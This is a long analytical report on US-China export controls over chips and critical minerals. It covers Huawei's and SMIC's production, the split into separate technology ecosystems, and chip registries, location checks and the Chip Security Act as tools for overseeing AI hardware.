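China responded on October 4 by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Honda stopped production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of the month and cut output in the United States and Canada. Honda later expected the shortage to cost it about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), equal to about half of Nexperia's yearly sales.

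China began to exempt civilian orders in early November, so the full block lasted about five weeks. Losing 70% of deliveries for five weeks uses up three and a half weeks of stock, enough to stop a carmaker with two weeks' supply but not one with a month's. Infineon, Onsemi and others sell similar chips, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it, which can take months. Nexperia was therefore a chokepoint for buyers with small stocks, even though its products were old and cheap and had several competitors.

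AI servers also contain many small power transistors and protective diodes. A missing two-cent part can delay a server full of expensive accelerators, although no large server maker reported a stoppage in 2025.

The relief was partial because the company had split. In late October, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's restrictions remain, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of 2026, and it reported a loss of 406 million yuan (about $60 million).

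In August 2026 the Chinese unit announced a domestic supply of replacement 12-inch wafers, after 330 days of disruption (DIGITIMES, *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026). This is a useful real-world example of how long substitution takes, and 330 days is long for such simple chips. If headquarters had taken as long to replace Dongguan, and China had kept its block in place, customers would have lost more than seven months of Nexperia's output, minus whatever they had in stock.

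Nexperia could end up with increasingly separate Chinese and European networks, according to *One Nexperia, two supply chains* (Li, 2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

### The truce

China's October rules were partly a response to the affiliates rule, which Beijing condemned within about an hour of its announcement. The affiliates rule could have covered thousands of subsidiaries not themselves on the Entity List, and China believed that the United States had promised no new technology restrictions during trade talks. But Beijing had created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods in October 2024, well before the affiliates rule. President Trump responded to China's new rules by threatening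 an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, China suspended its October controls for a year and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, 2026. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut some tariffs. Either government can restore its suspended rules quickly, without drafting new ones.

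China kept most of its older controls. Exporters still need licenses for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They also need licenses for gallium and germanium, since China suspended only the ban on selling those metals to the United States. The ban on exports to American military users also remains.

Smaller measures continued during the truce. In June 2026, China added ten American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026).

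On November 9, China extended the suspension of its October controls to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended a pause on restrictions against 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The United States extended its suspension of expanded end-user controls for affiliates to the same date (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

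The pause in controls on gallium, germanium and antimony ends on January 27, 2027, later than the measures that expire on January 10. The ministry's announcement of November 24 sets a period from November 28, 2026, to January 27, 2027, and both Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) give these dates. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) wrongly describes the extension as bringing the pause into line with the measures that expire on January 10.

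China granted this extension a week after its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on renting chips abroad "if the US persists" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). China could have retaliated simply by letting the gallium pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what to do. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch."

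### Do the two countries deter each other?

A common reading of the truce is that each country can now hurt the other so badly that neither dares to escalate. In autumn 2025, both governments announced sweeping controls and suspended them within about six weeks, which supports this view. Washington has also been careful since then. In December 2025 it decided to put tariffs on older Chinese chips but set the rate at zero until June 2027.

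The IEA estimates that the full October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of goods that depend on the minerals. The likely loss is smaller, because officials would approve some licenses and companies would use stocks or redesign products. But even a small fraction of that figure would far exceed what China earns from rare-earth exports.

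The November chip rule is evidence that China's controls do not strongly deter American chip restrictions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The United States restricted that supply anyway, and China held back. Beijing may have feared American retaliation, but it had other reasons to wait. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, and Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

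Deterrence therefore seems to work better against a complete cutoff than against gradual tightening. Scholars of nuclear strategy describe a similar problem, in which two countries that both fear all-out war may feel safer starting small conflicts. Some experts think even this limited calm is fragile. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) calls the Busan truce a façade. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that escalating to force concessions has become a dead end that damages companies and allies without creating stable leverage.

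How long deterrence lasts depends on how quickly each country can replace what the other supplies. Of China's minerals, gallium looks easiest to replace. Schnebele lists about 100 tons of unused yearly capacity outside China, more than five times American consumption, although restarting old plants would take time and probably subsidies.

Alternative supplies of rare earths will take longer to build. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) that refining outside China is growing, but from a small base. The IEA finds that by 2035, existing and planned refineries outside China could process about two-thirds of the rare earths mined outside China, while planned magnet production would cover only one-third. One technique for making heat-resistant magnets also has only one equipment supplier outside China,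 whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

On current plans, China's leverage over magnets could last until 2035, longer than it may take China to make its own EUV machines in volume. But building up magnet supply outside China is easier to speed up than developing EUV machines. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over a decade, roughly what TSMC spends on plants and equipment in one year. Several countries already know how to refine rare earths and make magnets, though at higher cost, whereas no company besides ASML has ever sold an EUV machine. If the United States and its allies pay for new plants, China's leverage over magnets will probably fade before their leverage over EUV machines does.

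Buyers may not pay more for minerals from outside China. The Northern Miner's *China truce could stall Canada's rare earths* (2026) argues that a longer truce reassures manufacturers and makes competing mines harder to finance. Worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025. China can slow the loss of its leverage by not restricting exports, because buyers who receive cheap magnets on time have little reason to sign contracts with more expensive suppliers. American restraint on chip export controls would do less to slow China's move away from American chips, because China already discourages its companies from relying on them.

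The two kinds of leverage also work at different speeds. A magnet shortage can stop a car factory within weeks, but Chinese fabs can run for months or years on the tools they already have. This makes mineral controls better for forcing a quick concession and chip controls better for slowing a competitor over a decade. If Beijing believed that new refineries outside China would soon make its mineral controls useless, it might be tempted to use those controls before then.

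The MATCH Act could test China's restraint more severely than the November rule, because it threatens the machines that Chinese fabs already use. If Congress passes it in December, China will have to decide within weeks whether to extend the suspensions of its mineral controls again.

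## How separate American and Chinese technology ecosystems form

A government that uses a chokepoint against another country gives that country a reason to build its own version of whatever it might lose. China now makes its own AI accelerators, networks and AI software, and it restricts imports of better American chips so that its companies will use Chinese technology. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will still produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Most other countries buy American chips and use both American and Chinese AI models.

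### Why countries pay to depend less on each other

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a powerful country, the hegemon, that threatens to cut foreign companies off from something it controls. A company obeys as long as

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

where *V* is what the company earns with access, *T* is the cost of obeying, and *V*° is what it earns without access. The hegemon can therefore make demands that cost the company up to *V* − *V*°.

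A hypothetical cloud company earns $100 million a year with American chips and would earn $40 million without them. The United States can make demands that cost the company up to $60 million a year, such as paying a tariff or turning away certain customers. At that limit, the company gains nothing from having American chips.

The company's government could respond by developing a domestic chip. Suppose this costs the country $20 million a year and raises the company's earnings without American chips to $70 million. The United States can then demand only $30 million. If every dollar the company gives up is worth a dollar to the United States, the results are:

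| | Company's country keeps | United States gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic chip | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| Domestic chip | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| No domestic chip, and a US promise to demand at most $40 million | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million |

The domestic chip makes the country $10 million better off but wastes $20 million overall. Both countries would do better if the United States limited its demands and the other country trusted it to keep to those limits. Clayton and colleagues think this is partly why powerful countries set up bodies such as the World Trade Organization, since rules that restrain a dominant country can keep others from leaving its network.

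The waste grows when many countries protect themselves separately. Payment systems and AI software become more useful as more people use them, so each country that leaves makes the shared system worse for the rest. Governments consider the independence they would gain by leaving but ignore this harm to others. Suppose departures reduced *V* in the example from $100 million to $85 million. Even with the American promise, the country would then keep only $45 million, so it would do better to build its own chip and leave too. The paper calls this cycle of departures a "fragmentation doom loop."

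In the simplest version of the paper's model, every country bans the hegemon's product and subsidizes its own. The ban makes sense because the domestic product needs customers to improve, and it loses one whenever a company uses the foreign product instead.

This theory describes the sale of H200s to China better than it describes the original chip controls. The 25% American tariff on H200s bound for China is a fairly literal *T*. But when the controls began in 2022, the United States did not offer China access to the best chips in return for obedience. A country that is cut off has even more reason to build its own chips, because it has no access left to protect.

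Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches a monopoly. If it withholds a share *ω* of a foreign input, the price of that input to the target rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. The paper uses a *σ* of 6 for ordinary goods and 1.78 for financial services, which gives these factors:

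| Share withheld | Ordinary goods | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |

For an input as hard to replace as financial services, reducing the hegemon's share from 95% to 85% lowers the price factor by about three-quarters. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become much safer with little fragmentation if they diversified only the inputs that a hegemon nearly monopolizes. They give no separate estimate for AI chips, and their 2019 trade data group chips and rare earths with other goods.

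### Huawei's Ascend chips and their rivals

Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions, the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT for writing answers. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
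|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2026 | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The 950DT's lower price makes up for some of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

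Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips has grown quickly. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI puts production at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei seems to have exceeded its own plans. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company was targeting up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each.

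Epoch AI worked out the 2026 figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore contain foreign memory. They provide more than two-fifths of the total computing power because the older 910C has a higher rated speed than the 950. The 910C's dies are much larger, and many came from TSMC.

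Together, the 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, slightly more than the world had at the end of 2025.

Huawei's stocks of foreign memory will probably run out this year. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, it will produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

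These forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of memory production, and Huawei has since sped up its plans. In September it said the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). Each 960 should be about twice as fast as its predecessor. But Huawei also acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), and an earlier launch will help little if there is no memory for them.

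Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) gives Huawei a projected 60% of the Chinese market by the end of the year. Its domestic competitors include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. Biren, a much smaller designer than Huawei, earned $184 million in the first half, according to Hart. JPMorgan expected Baidu's chip revenue to reach 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in 2026, according to IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025).

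These companies compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory. They also divide developers' efforts, since software tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips needs more work to run on Cambricon chips.

### SMIC's capacity and yields

SMIC reported a monthly capacity of 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers at the end of September, up 10% from a year earlier, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). That equals about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced fabs use. Most of this capacity is for older kinds of chips. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, about an eighth of the September total, and 80,000 in 2027.

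SMIC's yields are low but improving. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. Huawei has also shrunk the dies, from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. If 40% of the larger dies worked, the yield formula for foundries suggests that 58% of the smaller ones would.

About 140 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would supply around 40 chips. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 2,200 wafers a month, less than a twentieth of SMIC's advanced capacity. This estimate excludes packaging failures and the other dies in each package, but the margin is wide enough to support SemiAnalysis's view that SMIC no longer limits Ascend production.

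However, JPMorgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend processor, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. At 1.5 million chips a year, Huawei would have about a million unfinished chips in production at any time, and its engineers would wait about eight months to see whether a change had worked.

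Because SMIC has no EUV machines, its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects a similar gap through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to use the same approach with a better process.

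### Using more chips and more power

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix with Ascend 910C chips could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a previous-generation Nvidia system, but used almost four times as much electricity.

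China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, although much of it was solar and wind.

Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, which on paper equal about 1,200 Nvidia B300s. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links, which can become congested.

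How much this matters depends on the model. Many recent models consist of hundreds of smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores less and does less work. The chips then exchange large numbers of very short messages. Huawei's network is fairly well suited to this traffic and less suited to other tasks. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well the system works.

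Large systems also break down more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a system of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a system of 1,200 chips about every day and a half.

### CANN and CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free software framework that Meta originally developed. PyTorch runs each calculation using a kernel, a small program tuned for one type of chip. Nvidia has developed its kernels and programming tools, called CUDA, since 2007. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. If CANN lacks a fast kernel for some step, Huawei's chips run that step slowly until an engineer writes one.

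Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

Training is the harder test because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run on them and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs use more domestic chips than they used to, but according to Epoch AI they still choose Nvidia when they can.

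Some developers have trained large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 Huawei used about 6,000 of them to train Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. The Chinese lab Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. These examples show that Huawei's CANN software can support training large models, though Huawei had its own engineers to fix problems.

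Serving a finished model is easier because engineers can adapt the software once and use it for millions of requests. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, a free program for running models on Huawei's chips, supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. He also quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology researcher, who says Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many of the tasks companies wanted H200s for.

CANN will probably improve faster as more people use it. Nvidia learned much of what it knows from leading AI labs that pushed its chips to their limits and reported problems. Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, and many publish details of their models that would help its designers. Huawei also announced in 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code so that others could fix and extend it. Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive this way but is still years behind.

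### How Beijing encourages the split

Beijing both subsidizes Chinese chips and restricts American ones, as the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model predicts. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule covers much of the market, because Chinese AI data centers had received more than $100 billion of state money since 2021.

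Local governments help with running costs too. The *Financial Times* reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers with Chinese chips, which used 30–50% more power than Nvidia's H20 for the same work.

For private companies, Beijing has relied more on instructions and import approvals. In September 2025, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China. Beijing then held back the H200 after Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

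In July 2026 China relented slightly, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, The Straits Times, 2026). The total might stay below 200,000. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the 100,000 or so chips that Washington would let each company buy had to stay outside the mainland.

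By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s in the quarter that ended on October 25.

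The reported size of the stockpile is doubtful. At around $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia sold in that quarter. Nvidia may have made some of the sales earlier, or the sources may have exaggerated. If the figure is right, Beijing is leaving the equivalent of about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output in warehouses while Chinese companies are short of computing power.

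The restrictions do little for Huawei's sales this year, since it already sells all it can make, but they assure Chinese chip designers of customers when memory supplies improve and push developers to learn CANN now. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Tao, expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch. The restrictions also hurt Chinese AI companies, and Beijing's brief opening in July suggests that officials know how much.

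### Washington's full-package exports

The United States is trying to make other countries depend on American technology before China has much to offer them. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support selected packages with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

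Selling everything together makes it harder for customers to switch later. A country that buys only chips can run Chinese models on them, but one that also buys American cloud services and applications has more to replace. In the model above, a good package raises *V* and therefore American leverage.

American export controls work against this program because they change so often. A buyer planning a data center for ten years cannot know what the next rule will be. By Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, the United States would attract more buyers if it could commit to stable rules.

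### How other countries choose

Other countries can't yet buy many Chinese accelerators, because Huawei can't meet demand at home. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the Middle East and Thailand but had made no deals. By September 2026, Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

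Washington also discourages such sales. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because the chips were probably made with American technology and without a license. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI system, then withdrew the statement.

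The Gulf states have mostly chosen American chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reached a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. If all 500,000 were B300s, they would have almost twice the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Washington's first approvals, in November 2025, were much smaller, allowing G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 top chips each.

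But the same countries also use Chinese AI. Alibaba runs data centers in Dubai, and Saudi Aramco has used DeepSeek's models in its own data center. In 2025, researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep using it, so Beijing gains much less leverage from supplying such models than Washington gains from supplying chips.

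Southeast Asian countries hedge in a similar way. Singapore imports Nvidia's chips, but in 2025 its national AI program switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen to build a model of the region's languages. Data centers in the region also earn a lot from Chinese customers, and the United States now wants them to limit how much they serve these customers. Nvidia reportedly told operators in November to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*.

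A follow-up paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger helps explain why pressure often falls on companies instead of governments. A company complies if doing so costs it less than losing access, even when its compliance is worth far more to the hegemon. A Malaysian data center may give up Chinese customers to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, without considering the harm to other Malaysian businesses.

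European buyers have even less choice in hardware. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security requirements for them. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, uses about 24,000 Nvidia processors.

Some European institutions are trying to depend less on American software. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had never cut off services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

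### What a full split would cost

Economists have estimated the cost of much deeper splits than the present one:

| Estimate | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and SIA, 2021 | Each major region makes all the chips it uses | At least $1 trillion of extra investment; chip prices 35–65% higher |
| International Monetary Fund economists, 2021 | Rival blocs stop trading high-tech goods and share less knowledge | About 5% of GDP for many countries |
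| World Trade Organization economists, 2022 | Two blocs stop almost all trade with each other, so ideas spread less | Up to 12% of income in some regions, most in poorer ones |

The World Trade Organization estimate is the highest because it covers nearly all goods and counts knowledge that poorer countries would no longer gain through trade. None of the three estimates is a good measure of what the split costs today, because China and the United States still trade heavily and all three came before the AI boom. If AI speeds up growth as much as its developers expect, losing access to advanced chips would cost more than these figures suggest. The estimates also leave out the security that governments hope to gain.

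The chip estimate assumes complete self-sufficiency, which is the most expensive way to become safer. If the price formula above is roughly right, adding a second supplier for the few inputs that one supplier nearly monopolizes would cost much less and remove much of a hegemon's leverage.

### How far the split has gone

The split is clearest in new chip purchases. Nvidia has stopped selling to China, and hardly anyone outside China buys Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese data centers still contain a mix of American and Chinese designs. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to earlier estimates of China's stock suggests that Chinese-designed accelerators now provide about half of those data centers' computing power.

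Few of those accelerators are fully Chinese. SMIC makes their processors with ASML's lithography machines, and many contain foreign memory. China would have to replace both the machines and the memory before its chip supply could survive a complete cutoff.

Software and models still move easily between the two countries. The program that runs DeepSeek's model on Ascend chips is an extension of vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese labs write their models in PyTorch, and American companies download those models. Neither government has found a practical way to stop people from copying free software, which benefits developers in both countries. As CANN improves, though, developers may tune more of this software for one country's chips, and models that run well on Ascend chips may run less well on Nvidia's.

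## What a divided supply chain means for AI oversight and international agreements

If governments ever agree to limit dangerous AI, they will need to know who has enough chips to break the agreement. Tracking this is much easier while a few companies make nearly all the chips. Chinese-made accelerators are still a small share of world output, but Huawei's 2026 production alone could fill dozens of large clusters, and foreign governments cannot inspect its production records. The United States and China resumed official talks on AI risks in 2026, and disputes over chips have not stopped them, but the two governments have announced nothing that would let either one check the other's chips.

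### Why chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for overseeing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, but chips are physical objects that can be counted and that sellers can refuse to supply. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. A few companies also control the key steps of chip production. Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, steer computing power toward beneficial uses, and enforce limits on reckless development.

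Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and monitoring how known chips are used. They think governments could already track new chips. They also consider monitoring known data centers feasible, since inspectors could cut the power if all else failed.

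Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. (Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a Chinese stock nearly twice as large, though the two counts may use different units.) Epoch AI's survey of data centers, which looked only for large sites, located 15% of the chips.

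Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. If better methods keep halving the compute needed every eight months or so, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 2,000 in a year and a half. Oversight based on chips would therefore get harder even if the supply chain did not split.

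### What each tool can establish

Export controls rely on officials being able to find out where chips go and who uses them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where a chip is, who is using it and what for. They think the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

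A chip registry would record the owner and location of every accelerator from the factory onward. Inspectors could test it by asking to see chips at random. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks reveal at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors who asked to see 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 2,000, they would need to ask for about 1,500 to have the same chance. Sampling works well for registered chips, but it cannot detect chips that were never registered.

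Location checks would show whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. A chip that replies this fast to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the key or moving the key to another device.

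Smuggling across a nearby border is harder to detect by timing a chip's responses. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, a distance that adds only 1.5 milliseconds to a round trip through optical fiber, so an ordinary network detour could look like smuggling. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case investigators would know which chip had stopped responding but not where it was. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that these location checks are affordable and would produce useful leads, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers.

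Reporting by cloud providers would show who rents large amounts of computing power. Location checks don't show this, so a chip in Malaysia that serves ByteDance would pass all of them. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on the same kind of information, and customers can evade the rule and the reporting in the same ways. Records of rented hours also don't show what customers used them for.

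On-chip verification could show what a chip has done. For example, chips could store a digital fingerprint of a model at regular points during training. An inspector would later rerun a short part of the training with the declared program and data, and check that the result matched the next fingerprint. A match would be good evidence that the developer had described that run honestly. It would not rule out secret training on other chips, so this tool depends on a complete registry. It is also the least mature of the four tools. Inspectors would need to use the developer's data and code without being able to steal either.

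### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips harder to smuggle. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism must help reveal illegal diversion, but the department could choose among several kinds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals. A smuggler who runs a front company would be willing to sign a false statement, so the law's effect would depend heavily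 on which kind the department chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but that they should be random or come with very little notice, as nuclear inspections can.

The chip industry's trade group, SIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to SIA, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Reuters had already reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location. The technical objection to tracking is therefore weaker than SIA suggests, at least for Nvidia's newer chips.

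AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the final defense bill for 2027 includes the act. The bill was not yet law on December 9, when it was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If it passes in December 2026 with the one-year deadline unchanged, the requirement would start by December 2027.

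### What a second supply chain removes

| Tool | Chips from the shared supply chain | Chips from a separate Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers' records show how many chips exist | Outsiders must trust Chinese figures or estimate output |
| Location checks | Washington can make them a condition of export | Chinese designers would have to add them and let outsiders send messages |
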